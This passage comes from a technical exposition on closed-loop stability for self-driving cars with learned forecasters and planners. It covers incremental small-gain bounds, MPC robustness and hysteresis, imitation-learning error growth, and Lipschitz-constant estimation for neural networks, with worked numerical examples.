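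The incremental version solves this problem. Suppose the forecast errors in the two drives differ by at most $d + s\,|\tilde x - x|$, where $d$ now limits only the added shift and $s$ is the incremental gain of the error. If $G$ is also an incremental gain, the same algebra gives

$$|\tilde x - x| \le \frac{Gd}{1 - Gs} = B(d).$$

This bound has the form sought in the original question, and it shrinks to zero as $d$ does. However, it requires a stricter condition on the predictor, whose error must be small and must also change gradually as the car moves.

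Suppose the predictor in the gap example overstates the gap by 30 cm whenever the gap error is 1 m or more, and is otherwise perfect. Its error is never more than 0.3 times the gap error, so the ordinary theorem applies and the car always settles at the desired gap. In one drive the gap error has been 0.99 m for two steps, and in another it has been 1.01 m. The predictor overstates the gap only in the second drive. One second later the gap errors are 0 and −0.30 m, so a difference of 2 cm has become 30 cm. If the gap errors had started only a millimetre apart, on either side of the 1 m threshold, they would still differ by about 30 cm a second later.

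Some loops never recover from such differences. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025) discusses a loop with a proven finite gain that can settle into at least two different repeating patterns when its input is periodic. If a car in stop-and-go traffic behaved like this, a brief forecast error could permanently move it from one pattern to the other, even though both patterns satisfy the ordinary bound.

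*Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (2019) notes that the ordinary and incremental conditions are equivalent for linear systems that don't change over time. The distinction therefore didn't arise with margins and sensitivity functions. Zames knew of the distinction from the start and gave both versions of the theorem. In a passage that Heath and colleagues quote, he argued that the outputs of a stable loop should not be "critically sensitive to small changes in inputs".

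Heath and colleagues think engineers don't always need a finite incremental gain. They prove that certain loops without one still respond only slightly to weak noise if the other inputs settle to constant values. That result could apply to a car following another at steady speed, but not to a merge, where the other inputs keep changing.

The incremental version also guarantees that the loop has exactly one solution, whereas the ordinary theorem has to assume that a solution exists. Teel and colleagues give an example where that assumption can fail: two components that each pass their input through unchanged have a solution only if the outside inputs cancel. Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, prove the incremental version by showing that one trip around the loop is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate signals closer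 together. Repeating the trip therefore converges to the single solution. In the circular dependency between plan and forecast that Mustafa and colleagues described, alternating between predictor and planner would likewise converge to a single consistent pair if the product of their incremental gains were below one.

The loop gain must also stay below one by a fixed margin. Chaffey and colleagues show why with a component that outputs $-\arctan(u)$ for an input $u$. Any two of its outputs are closer together than the inputs that produced them, but the ratio of the output distance to the input distance approaches 1 near zero. When the component feeds back on itself with a gain of 1, the loop's incremental gain is infinite. For example, an input of 0.001 produces an output of about −0.14.

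### Gains that depend on size

A single slope bound describes many real errors poorly. Suppose a predictor's extra error grows as fast as the deviation at first but never exceeds 0.9 m. The slope bound is $s = 1$, which is too large for the linear theorem. But the total error can't exceed 1.2 m, so the car can't deviate by more than $\tfrac{5}{3} \times 1.2 = 2.0$ m.

Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, generalise this idea by replacing gain numbers with functions. Their theorem builds on input-to-state stability (ISS), which Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, describes as combining stability under different starting conditions with robustness to disturbances. Each component must satisfy

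$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|, t) + \gamma(|u|) + c,$$

where $u$ is the input. The function $\beta$ covers the effect of the starting state and fades to zero over time. The gain function $\gamma$ starts at zero and increases with the size of the input, and the constant $c$ can cover a fixed forecast error.

For two components with gain functions $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the small-gain condition is roughly $\gamma_1(\gamma_2(r)) < r$. A deviation of size $r$ must come back smaller after one trip, which means that the composition of the gains must stay below the identity function. In exact form, Jiang and colleagues require

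$$(\mathrm{Id} + \rho_2)\circ\gamma_2\circ(\mathrm{Id} + \rho_1)\circ\gamma_1(r) \le r \quad\text{for all } r \ge r_0,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity and the functions $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ supply a margin that grows without limit. If both gains are linear, this reduces to a product below one. The condition can fail for deviations smaller than $r_0$, in which case the theorem guarantees only that the car ends up near the target.

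This version also applies to components with no finite linear gain. In one example from Teel and colleagues, one component's output grows as $\varepsilon(e^{r}-1)$, where $r$ is the size of its input, while the other component clips its input at 1 and has a gain of $\gamma$ below that. Their condition is $|\varepsilon| < 1/(e^{\gamma}-1)$, or about 0.23 for $\gamma = \tfrac{5}{3}$. Clipping keeps the exponential growth from compounding around the loop. Steering and braking limits clip a planner's commands in a similar way, but a car's position can keep drifting after its steering angle reaches the limit.

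General theorems tend to give looser bounds than a calculation for one specific loop. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems, Incremental Stability, Detectability* (Ingalls and Sontag, 2002) proves a version that also applies to incremental stability but triples the constant terms in the final bound. That increase could easily make the bound larger than the clearance between a car and a cyclist.

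### When the gains hold only nearby

Engineers can measure a slope bound only where they have data. Suppose tests support $s = 0.3$ for deviations up to $R$. The deviation bound then holds only if

$$\frac{Gd}{1 - Gs} \le R.$$

If the deviation bound fits inside the tested region, a car that starts at the desired gap can't leave that region. At each step, all the earlier deviations were inside the region, so the slope bound applied to them, and the next deviation is inside it too. With $R = 1.5$ m, the bound of 1.0 m fits. With $R = 0.8$ m it doesn't, and the theorem gives no guarantee, because the car might reach deviations where the error is unknown. To get a guarantee in that case, engineers would have to reduce the fixed error from 0.3 m to 0.24 m.

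The forecast error may also grow faster than in proportion to the car's deviation from the desired gap. Suppose the extra error is $0.2r^2$ metres at a deviation of $r$ metres. It is 2 mm at a deviation of 10 cm but 5 m at a deviation of 5 m, so no finite slope bounds it at every deviation. With $d = 0.3$ m, one trip around the loop turns a deviation of $r$ into at most $0.5 + r^2/3$, which is less than $r$ only for deviations between 0.63 m and 2.37 m. A car that starts at the desired gap stays within 0.63 m of it. If something else pushes the car past 2.37 m, the deviation may grow.

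This local bound also requires the fixed error $d$ to be small. As $d$ increases, the range of safe deviations narrows, and it disappears at 0.45 m. A slightly worse predictor would therefore lose the guarantee completely, even though the bound at 0.45 m is still only 1.5 m. Jiang and colleagues also give a local result, which says that the loop is stable near the target if all the constant terms are zero and the gain condition holds for small deviations. In driving, the fixed error is never zero, so the calculation has to include it.

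### Using what is known about the error

If engineers know more about the error than its size, they can often prove stability for larger errors. One tool for this is the structured singular value, written $\mu$. It applies when the rest of the loop is linear and the uncertainty consists of separate blocks, each of which affects only certain signals. At each frequency, a matrix $M$ describes how the outputs of these blocks return to their inputs, and

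$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \Delta \text{ has the assumed structure and } \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}}.$$

The minimum is the size of the smallest allowed error that can sustain an oscillation at that frequency. The loop is stable for all errors smaller than 1 divided by the largest $\mu$ over all frequencies.

Suppose a predictor makes separate errors about a car ahead and a cyclist alongside. At the worst frequency, an error about the car shifts the ego vehicle relative to the cyclist by a factor of 2, and an error about the cyclist shifts it relative to the car by a factor of 0.1. Assume there are no other effects. Treating both errors as one block gives a gain of 2, so the small-gain theorem requires an error gain below 0.5. But a disturbance must pass through both errors to return to where it started, and the vehicle's two factors multiply to 0.2. The structured calculation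 therefore allows both error gains to rise to about 2.2.

This improvement requires each error to depend only on the distance from its own road user. A network that forecasts all road users together may violate that assumption, because moving closer to the cyclist can also change the forecast for the car. Engineers must also know whether each block is a constant or a linear system with delays. For the gap example, $\mu$ gives the exact limit of 1 for a constant scaling error, but 0.71 if the error can include a delay. Standard $\mu$ analysis doesn't cover errors that are nonlinear or change over time.

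Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) can describe those errors. Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, developed a general stability theorem based on them, and the journal article of the same title followed in 1997. An IQC is an inequality between the input $v$ and output $w$ of an uncertain component:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \begin{bmatrix}\hat v\\ \hat w\end{bmatrix}^{*}\Pi(j\omega)\begin{bmatrix}\hat v\\ \hat w\end{bmatrix} d\omega \ge 0,$$

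where hats mark Fourier transforms, the star marks the conjugate transpose, and the matrix $\Pi$ encodes what engineers know about the component. If $\Pi$ has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inequality means that the output has no more energy than the input, and the result is the small-gain theorem. Other choices of $\Pi$ can describe the output's sign, its slope or its timing. The loop is stable if the linear part satisfies the reverse inequality with a margin at every frequency. The IQC must also hold, and the loop must have a solution, when engineers scale the uncertain component down by any factor between 0 and 1.

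Megretski and Rantzer apply the method to a loop whose control signal saturates, meaning that it can't go beyond ±1. They ask how large the controller gain $k$ can be:

| What the proof uses about the saturation | Stability proved for |
|---|---|
| Its output is never larger than its input | $k < 1.37$, with any delay |
| Its output also has the same sign as its input (circle criterion) | $k < 8.12$, without delay |
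| It also responds in the same way at all times (Popov criterion) | $k < 8.90$, without delay |
| It also never decreases as the input grows, and treats positive and negative inputs alike (Zames–Falb multipliers) | every $k > 0$, without delay |

The loop without delay is stable at every gain, so the limit of 1.37 arises because the small-gain theorem uses so little information about the saturation. Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) are easy to combine, because a weighted sum of valid constraints is also valid, and a computer can search for the best weights. Megretski and Rantzer note that if no combination proves stability, some component satisfies all the constraints and makes the loop unstable. Engineers would then have to establish another fact about their component to prove that the loop is stable.

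The most powerful constraints in the table don't help compare two drives. According to Heath and colleagues, the Zames–Falb multipliers guarantee a finite ordinary gain but not a finite incremental gain. The circle criterion gives an incremental guarantee when the component's slope is limited, as it is for saturation. A bound on the difference between two runs would therefore reach only 8.12 in this example. Chaffey and colleagues prove an incremental IQC theorem, but its constraints must hold for the difference between any two signals, which rules out some of the facts that make IQCs effective.

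Saturation is simple enough that engineers can check it from its graph. Proving a similar constraint for a predictor, which takes in many tracks and a map, is much harder. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list small-gain design as one way to build controllers around neural-network models of a system's motion. The stability guarantees they list for this approach rely on Lipschitz constants or on local sector bounds, which keep a component's output between two straight lines over a limited range of inputs.

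### Conditions for a valid deviation bound

To use $B(d) = Gd/(1 - Gs)$ for a car with a learned predictor, engineers need to establish the following:

- **A finite gain $G$ for the planner and vehicle.** It must be an incremental gain, and it must hold at every speed and in every manoeuvre that the bound covers. A planner that jumps between two plans breaks this condition.
- **A finite slope bound $s$ for the forecast error.** This must also be incremental. An average slope from test data isn't enough, because a single steep region along the car's path can invalidate the bound.
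- **A known limit $d$ on the added shift.** The limit has to cover the worst case, including a change in predicted intent, and not just the average error.
- **A loop gain $Gs$ below one by a fixed margin.** The margin has to allow for mistakes in measuring both numbers.
- **One measure of signal size throughout.** Multiplying a peak gain for the planner by an energy gain for the predictor doesn't give a valid loop gain.
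- **A region that contains both drives.** The gains must hold everywhere within the deviation bound around the unperturbed path, and that path itself must stay where engineers have checked them.
- **Every route by which the car's motion affects the forecast.** If other people react to the car, their reactions have to be part of one of the gains.

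## How far a plan moves when the forecast changes

The deviation bound $Gd/(1-Gs)$ requires the planner and vehicle together to have a finite incremental gain $G$. The gain was finite in the gap example because the planner followed a fixed linear rule. Real planners solve an optimisation problem or run a neural network, and their gain can be close to 1 in one scene and infinite in another.

### When the best plan changes gradually

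Suppose the ego vehicle drives between two lines of traffic, and the planner tries to stay in the middle of the space between them. Let $x_t$ be the vehicle's sideways position at step $t$, $u_t$ its sideways move, and $r_t$ the forecast middle of the space. The planner minimises

$$\sum_t (x_t - r_t)^2 + u_t^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t,$$

where the first term penalises being off-centre and the second penalises abrupt moves. With a long horizon, the best first move is

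$$u_0 = -0.618\,x_0 + \sum_{\tau\ge 1} 0.382^{\tau}\, r_\tau.$$

A 1 m forecast error at a single future step changes the planner's first move less the further ahead that step is. An error one step ahead changes the move by 38 cm, two steps ahead by 15 cm, five steps ahead by 8 mm, and ten steps ahead by less than 0.1 mm. The effect shrinks because moving now for a distant change would leave the planner off-centre at every step in between.

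The effect of a wrong move fades at the same rate, because 38% of any offset remains after each step. If every point of every forecast is off by at most $d$, each move is off by at most $0.618d$, and the total offset is at most $0.618d\,(1 + 0.382 + 0.146 + \dots) = d$. The incremental gain $G$ is therefore 1.

Penalizing sideways moves more heavily makes the plan smoother, but also makes it depend much more on the later part of the forecast, which is usually the least accurate. If the penalty is 100 times as large, $G$ is still 1, but the factor of 0.382 rises to 0.905, so an error ten steps ahead has 41% of the effect of an error one step ahead.

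### From one action to a whole drive

*Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu et al., 2022) proves a similar result for MPC with nonlinear dynamics and constraints. It compares the path MPC follows using imperfect forecasts with the optimal path given full knowledge of the future. Let $\rho_{t,\tau}$ be the error in the forecast made at step $t$ for $\tau$ steps later, and let $k$ be the planning horizon.

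The argument starts from a perturbation bound. Near the optimal path, a forecast error of size $\rho$ that lies $\tau$ steps ahead changes the current action by at most $H\lambda^\tau\rho$, where $\lambda < 1$ and $H \ge 1$ are constants. After $t$ steps, a shift in the vehicle's position is at most $H\lambda^t$ times its original size. In the example above, $H = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.382$. For nonlinear systems, these bounds hold only within some radius $R$ of the optimal path.

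Adding up the effects of all the forecast errors bounds the error $e_t$ in each action, measured against the best action from the same position:

$$e_t \le H\sum_{\tau=0}^{k-1}\lambda^\tau \rho_{t,\tau} + 2RH\lambda^k.$$

The last term arises because the plan covers only $k$ steps and needs a target end point, which can be up to $2R$ from the right one. A longer horizon makes this term smaller.

The rest of the proof is an induction. An action error of $e$ moves the vehicle by at most $L_g e$, where $L_g$ is the largest change in the next position per unit change in the action. Because these offsets fade, they never add up to more than $HL_g e/(1-\lambda)$. If that total is at most $(1-\lambda)R/H$, the vehicle is still in the region where the perturbation bounds hold, so its next action error is small too, and so on for the whole drive. This works if

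$$H\sum_{\tau=0}^{k-1}\lambda^\tau \rho_{t,\tau} + 2RH\lambda^k \le \frac{(1-\lambda)^2R}{H^2L_g}.$$

The vehicle then stays within $(1-\lambda)R/H$ of the optimal path. Lin and colleagues mainly use this to bound MPC's extra cost, but the relevant quantity for closed-loop deviation is the radius.

The condition can be very strict. With $\lambda = 0.8$, $R = 1$ m, and $H = L_g = 1$, the planner needs a horizon of at least 18 steps even if forecasts are perfect. With 25 steps, the theorem allows forecast errors of up to 6.5 mm and guarantees that the vehicle stays within 20 cm of the optimal path. The allowed error grows in proportion to $R$, so for the theorem to cover errors of 30 cm, the best plan would have to change gradually everywhere within 46 m of the optimal path.

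For linear systems without constraints, the perturbation bounds hold everywhere, so $R$ can be as large as necessary, and Lin and colleagues allow errors of any size in the forecast disturbances. In the nonlinear case, they also require the planner's chosen end point to lie within $R$ of the optimal path, which they admit is difficult to ensure because that path is generally unknown. They do not guarantee that the planner will always find a path that satisfies its constraints.

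The theorem covers only forecast errors that don't depend on the vehicle's own motion. With replayed traffic, the induction should also work for errors that do depend on it if engineers use the largest error the predictor could make anywhere within the guaranteed radius. But in the numerical example, even a predictor with no fixed error would then need a slope bound below 0.033, meaning its error could grow by only about 3 cm per metre of deviation. If other people react to the vehicle, there is no fixed optimal path to compare with.

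### Passing on the left or the right

The plan does not change gradually with the forecast when two very different plans are almost equally good. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving straight ahead at sideways position 0, and the forecast puts an obstacle in front of it at sideways position $p$, where left is positive. The planner chooses the smallest swerve that leaves the required 2 m of clearance.

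If $p$ is −1 cm, the obstacle is slightly to the right, and the vehicle passes on the left at +1.99 m. If $p$ is +1 cm, it passes on the right at −1.99 m. A 2 cm change in the forecast moves the plan by 3.98 m, a ratio of 199. For forecasts of −1 mm and +1 mm the ratio is 1,999, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so the planner has no finite incremental gain.

On either side of zero, the plan moves 1 cm for each centimetre the forecast moves. Once the obstacle is more than 2 m to one side, the plan doesn't move with the forecast at all. Testing could easily miss the jump at zero. If engineers compared random pairs of forecasts 2 cm apart, all within 2 m of zero, only about one pair in 200 would straddle the jump.

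Jumps like this can make a planner unstable. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) describes MPC schemes that are stable without disturbances but lose that stability under arbitrarily small ones. According to their earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), this can happen when the optimisation includes constraints on the system's state, such as areas it must stay out of, or when a planner with a short horizon has to finish at a specified point. The disturbances keep the system far from its goal even though the planner can still solve its problem at every step, so engineers would get no warning from a solver failure.

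The conference paper also explains that a total loss of robustness can't happen in linear systems with convex constraints, and that it requires a control law that jumps somewhere. A set of positions is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The positions that avoid an obstacle don't form a convex set, because a line from the left side to the right side goes through the obstacle.

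### Why faster replanning can make things worse

*Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, 2007) shows that frequent replanning makes a planner more vulnerable to forecast errors near a choice between left and right, even though it seemed to be the main protection against them.

The planner passes an obstacle on the left from some positions and on the right from others, with a boundary in between. Suppose the vehicle is just left of the boundary, but measurement noise makes it appear just right of it. The planner steers right, toward the boundary or slightly past it. In the next cycle, noise in the other direction can make the planner steer back to the left. The vehicle can therefore stay near the boundary, which leads into the obstacle.

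Measurement noise can keep a planner from settling on which side to pass an obstacle if the noise is about as large as the distance the vehicle moves between plans. Tuna and colleagues prove this for any planner that uses only the current measurement. For a vehicle moving sideways at 1 m/s, 10 cm of noise is enough if it replans ten times a second, and 1 cm is enough if it replans 100 times a second. An error in the obstacle's forecast position should have the same effect as an error in the vehicle's own position, since the choice of side depends on the difference between them.

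A vehicle steering toward a single point does not have this problem. However often it replans, it ends up within a distance of that point proportional to the noise.

The proof is about the worst possible noise, and random noise does much less harm. In simulations, a vehicle moving at constant speed approached a block one unit wide, going diagonally up or down at each step. Its measured position had a random error of up to 0.8 units. Cutting the time step from 0.1 to 0.001 made the vehicle replan 100 times as often, but crashes rose only from 5,110 (10%) to 6,125 (12%) in 50,000 runs at each time step. The average number of direction changes per run rose from 2.6 to 263.

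### Hysteresis and its cost

Tuna and colleagues propose giving the planner a memory. In one version, which uses hysteresis, the planner records which side it has chosen and switches only when the cost of staying is more than $\mu$ times the cost of the best option, where $\mu > 1$.

For the obstacle example, let the cost be the size of the swerve and let $\mu = 1.4$. A vehicle that has chosen to pass on the left now switches only if the obstacle's forecast position moves more than 33 cm to the left of centre, so fluctuations of a few centimetres no longer make it change sides.

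In the simulations, hysteresis meant that the vehicle changed from up to down at one line and from down to up at another. Crashes became rarer as the lines moved apart:

| Distance between switching lines | Crashes in 50,000 runs, time step 0.1 | Crashes in 50,000 runs, time step 0.001 | Direction changes per run, time step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hysteresis) | 5,110 | 6,125 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1,575 | 2,638 | 101 |
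| 1.0 | 47 | 298 | 17.7 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

Tuna and colleagues also prove that noise can't cause a crash if it never exceeds half the distance between the lines and the vehicle starts far enough from the block. This holds however often the vehicle replans. For noise of 0.8 units, the proof requires the lines to be 1.6 units apart, slightly more than the 1.5 that was enough in the simulations.

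In the other version, the planner stores the next few moves of its last plan and keeps following them unless a new plan has a much lower objective value. In the test, a moving obstacle followed the vehicle's sideways movement one step behind to block its path. Ordinary MPC kept changing sides and never got past, but a planner that stored five moves with $\mu = 1.4$ reached its target.

Both versions make the vehicle slower to change plans when it should. In the obstacle example, it may swerve 2.33 m to the left when 1.67 m to the right would be enough. With hysteresis, the vehicle may also take longer to reach its goal as $\mu$ grows, and Tuna and colleagues warn that a controller with too large a $\mu$ can become "obstinate rather than decisive". With stored moves, increasing $\mu$ or the number of moves doesn't always improve robustness. Carrying out several moves before replanning is simpler,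 but it makes the vehicle react late to real changes.

Hysteresis moves the plan's 4 m jump away from the forecasts that the vehicle is currently receiving, but the plan still jumps when it switches, so the incremental gain is still infinite. While two drives stay on the same side of the obstacle, their plans differ only as much as their forecasts do, so $G = 1$ and the small-gain bound can apply. To use this bound, engineers would have to show that the forecasts in both drives stay clear of the switching threshold.

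The planner's first choice of side is still sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If the obstacle appears directly ahead, changing the forecast from −1 cm to +1 cm still makes the planner choose the opposite side, and hysteresis then keeps it on the side it chose. A contingency planner at least postpones that choice.

### When ordinary MPC is robust

Many MPC schemes tolerate small errors without any of these changes. *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) reviews and extends the conditions for this. The dynamics and cost functions must be continuous, the actions must have limits, and the cost must rise with distance from the target. Each plan must also end in a region close to the target where there is a known way to keep reducing the cost. If these conditions hold and the error is small enough, the vehicle settles within a distance of the target that depends on the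 size of the error.

They also prove a stronger result for quadratic costs. If the dynamics are differentiable and the target remains a resting point despite the model's errors, the vehicle converges exactly to the target. In one of their examples, a system moves $1+\theta$ times as far as the planner's model predicts. It converges for every constant $\theta$ between −1 and 7/3, so the real response can be up to 3.3 times the modelled one. This limit is like a gain margin. Near the target, the planner would correct 60% of the error per step if its model were right. At 3.3 times the modelled response, it corrects 200%, so each step overshoots by as much as the original error.

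These results don't transfer easily to driving in traffic. Kuntz and Rawlings leave out hard limits on the system's state, such as a forbidden zone around a cyclist, because they see no way to guarantee that the planner will still find an allowed path after a disturbance. Their general result allows a penalty for entering the zone, but there would still be two almost equally good ways around the cyclist. They also prove only that some tolerable error size exists, without giving a general formula for it.

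Other researchers do allow hard limits, but they need extra assumptions. In *Nominally Robust Model Predictive Control With State Constraints* (2007), Grimm, Messina and colleagues assume that the optimisation problem meets a robustness condition. In *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright need a local continuity assumption, which is presumably hard to satisfy where the planner changes sides.

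These guarantees also require the planner to steer toward a setpoint, which a planner that trades progress against comfort may not have. *Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (2024) treats other objectives separately.

This kind of robustness concerns distance from a target, which is the bigger limitation when comparing two drives. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) studies a system that only a discontinuous control law can stabilise, and proves that MPC controls it robustly. Each drive therefore ends up near the target, but two drives with almost identical disturbances may take very different routes to it. *Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2025) also notes that the robustness proof does not need a continuous control law.

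### Learned planners that choose from a list

Some learned planners jump from one path to another because they choose from a fixed set of candidates. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four such planners, which go straight from camera images to a path without a separate forecast. Each one scores its candidate paths and selects the highest-scoring one. Three of them have between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates.

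When two candidate paths have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order. With thousands of candidates, the new winner may be almost the same path as the old one, in which case the switch is harmless. But it may also pass on the other side of an obstacle, because the selection step doesn't require consecutive choices to be similar. According to *Off the Rails*, the score margins are often small, and none of the four planners checks the selected path for safety.

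Deliberately chosen changes to the camera images, too subtle to notice easily, reduced the planners' driving scores by 40% to 80%. At-fault collisions occurred in 1% to 11% of scenes with the original images and in 26% to 51% with the altered ones. But adding a patch with a random pattern hardly changed the average collision rate for three of the four planners. Ordinary testing could therefore greatly underestimate the worst-case gain.

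### Learned planners that imitate an expert

A network that computes its actions directly can avoid jumps, and its own incremental gain can be modest. But $G$ may still be infinite, because it describes the planner and vehicle together, and a smooth planner can steer a vehicle so that small errors grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can happen even when the controlled system is very stable. They consider a network that learns to copy an expert from recordings, without trying out its own actions. If two runs of the system start from different positions but receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. It also shrinks exponentially when the expert controls both runs.

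Nevertheless, there are systems of this kind for which every smooth, deterministic network can fail badly. If $\varepsilon$ is the level of error that a network can achieve on the expert's recordings, its error when it controls the system itself is, in the worst case, at least

$$C\,\min\left(1.05^{H}\varepsilon,\; c\right),$$

where $H$ now stands for the number of steps, $C$ is a constant, and the cap $c$ depends on how smooth the network is. Over the 150 cycles of a 15-second scene, $1.05^{H}$ is about 1,500.

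The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be stable in both cases, but it wouldn't copy the expert. A network that copies the expert closely enough destabilises one of the two systems. In a simulation of one such system, zero or random inputs led to larger errors at first than the learned networks did, but they did better in the end because their errors didn't accumulate.

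This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that driving is one of the hard cases. It also assumes that the system's dynamics are unknown. If they were known, the learner could consider only networks that keep the system stable. Engineers know fairly well how a car responds to steering and braking, so the theorem's assumption should be too pessimistic for a network that controls only the car's own motion.

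Simchowitz and colleagues also identify several ways to avoid exponential growth:

- **More varied recordings.** If the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, simple copying works, provided that the expert keeps the system stable. Yadav and Meisen's generated examples of recovery from mistakes may help for a similar reason.
- **Diffusion policies.** These networks generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They did better in the simulations than a network trained to output a single best action.
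- **Action chunking.** The network outputs a sequence of actions and the system carries out several of them before the network receives a new observation. Chunks of four or eight actions reduced the errors further.

Action chunking is essentially the same remedy as carrying out several moves before replanning, and it has the same drawback. At ten cycles a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds, which equals the entire delay margin in the gap example. None of these remedies is guaranteed to work if the system is unstable without control and the recordings are too narrow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some unstable systems, exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that learns only from recordings.

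They also give a condition under which errors stay under control. Suppose that with the network in control, the difference between two runs shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ per step, up to a constant $C$, and that the network has Lipschitz constant $L$. The extra cost of letting the network drive, added up over all steps, is then at most

$$\frac{C\,(2+L)}{1-\lambda}$$

times its total action error on the expert's recordings. With $C = 1$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and $L = 1$, this factor is 15, however long the drive lasts. The bound is an average over many drives, so it doesn't limit the peak deviation in any one of them. To use it, engineers would have to prove that the network and the vehicle are incrementally stable together, which requires a model of how the vehicle responds as well as the recordings.

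## How far a learned forecast moves when its input changes

The predictor contributes the slope bound $s$ to the loop gain $Gs$. This bound limits how fast the prediction error grows as the ego vehicle moves. With replayed traffic, the other agents' true future positions are fixed, so any change in the forecast when the ego vehicle moves changes the error by the same amount. The slope bound is then the incremental gain from the ego vehicle's track to the forecast. In the gap example, it had to be below 0.6.

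### Which inputs count

A network's Lipschitz constant is a single bound that applies across all its inputs, and a good predictor needs a large one. Suppose a predictor receives a neighbour's positions over the last second and forecasts six seconds ahead. Two possible constant-speed tracks differ by 1 cm at the start of that second and by 1 cm in the opposite direction at the end. The tracks are never more than 1 cm apart, but their speeds differ by 2 cm/s, so the correct forecasts are 13 cm apart after six seconds. Any predictor that gets both right has a Lipschitz constant of at least 13.

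Errors in a neighbour's observed track belong in $d$, because the ego vehicle's motion doesn't cause them. Only the gain from the ego vehicle's own track enters $s$, and it can be much smaller. This gain is zero for the crude rule that every agent keeps its speed and heading. Engineers could also make it zero for a learned predictor by removing the ego vehicle's track from the inputs, but the predictor then couldn't forecast that another driver will yield to the ego vehicle.

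### Multiplying the layers

Most networks alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a simple function to each number. A common choice is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The largest factor by which a matrix $W$ can stretch a difference between two inputs is its spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert$, and a ReLU never stretches a difference. The Lipschitz constant of a network with matrices $W_0, \dots, W_K$ is therefore at most

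$$\lVert W_K\rVert \cdots \lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_0\rVert.$$

This product is cheap to compute but often far too large. Suppose the first layer multiplies one signal by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the opposite:

$$W_0 = \begin{bmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has a norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But the signal that grows in the first layer shrinks in the second, and the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product bound assumes that the worst direction for one layer is also the worst direction for the next. With ten pairs of layers like this, the bound would be $10^{20}$ and the true constant would still be 1.

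Spectral norms use the energy measure, while the deviation bound uses peaks, so a Lipschitz constant also has to be converted before it can be used in the bound. If the predictor receives ten past positions of the ego vehicle, shifting every position by 10 cm is a change of 10 cm in the peak measure but 32 cm in the energy measure. A Lipschitz constant $L$ then guarantees only $s \le 3.2L$, so $L$ would have to be below 0.19 to guarantee that $s$ stays below 0.6.

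Power iteration, the usual way to compute the norms, approaches the true value from below. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that stopping it early makes the bound too small and the certificate wrong.

### Tighter bounds by optimisation

Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*), so no known method is fast for all large networks. LipSDP (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*) finds a tighter upper bound by treating each ReLU much as integral quadratic constraints treat saturation.

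Compare two runs of the network. If the input to neuron $i$ differs by $\Delta v_i$ between them, the output differs by some $\Delta w_i$ that has the same sign and is no larger, so $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \ge 0$. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for weights $t_i \ge 0$ and the smallest $\rho$ such that

$$\rho\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta y\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i)$$

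for all possible differences, where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences in the network's input and output. The right-hand side is never negative, so $\lVert\Delta y\rVert \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert$. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. In the example above, the weights 0.01 and 100 give $\rho = 1$, which is exact.

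Fazlyab and colleagues offer versions of LipSDP that trade accuracy for speed. LipSDP-Neuron chooses a weight for each neuron, as in this calculation. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, and its bound for the example is about 50. LipSDP-Network adds constraints that link pairs of neurons, but these do not always hold, so its result is not a guaranteed bound. For example, if the inputs to two ReLUs both rise by 1 while one is on and the other stays off, the outputs rise by 1 and 0, which the pair constraint rules out.

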